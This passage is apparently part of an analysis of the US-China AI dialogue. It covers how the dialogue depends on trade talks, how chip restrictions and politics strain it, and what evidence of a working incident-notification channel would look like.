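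Another weakness is that officials held the first AI dialogue in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions on AI chips as a threat to the improved relations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

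American voters may have more influence on other parts of the US-China relationship than on the AI dialogue. The consultant George Chen suggests in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a deal on farm exports would help Trump politically after his party's losses in agricultural states. Nobody has made a similar case for the AI dialogue, whose benefits are harder for voters to see.

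Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreed definition of a reportable incident, or a first real notification, would be evidence that the channel works. Another statement that humans must stay in control would be much weaker evidence, because Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026.
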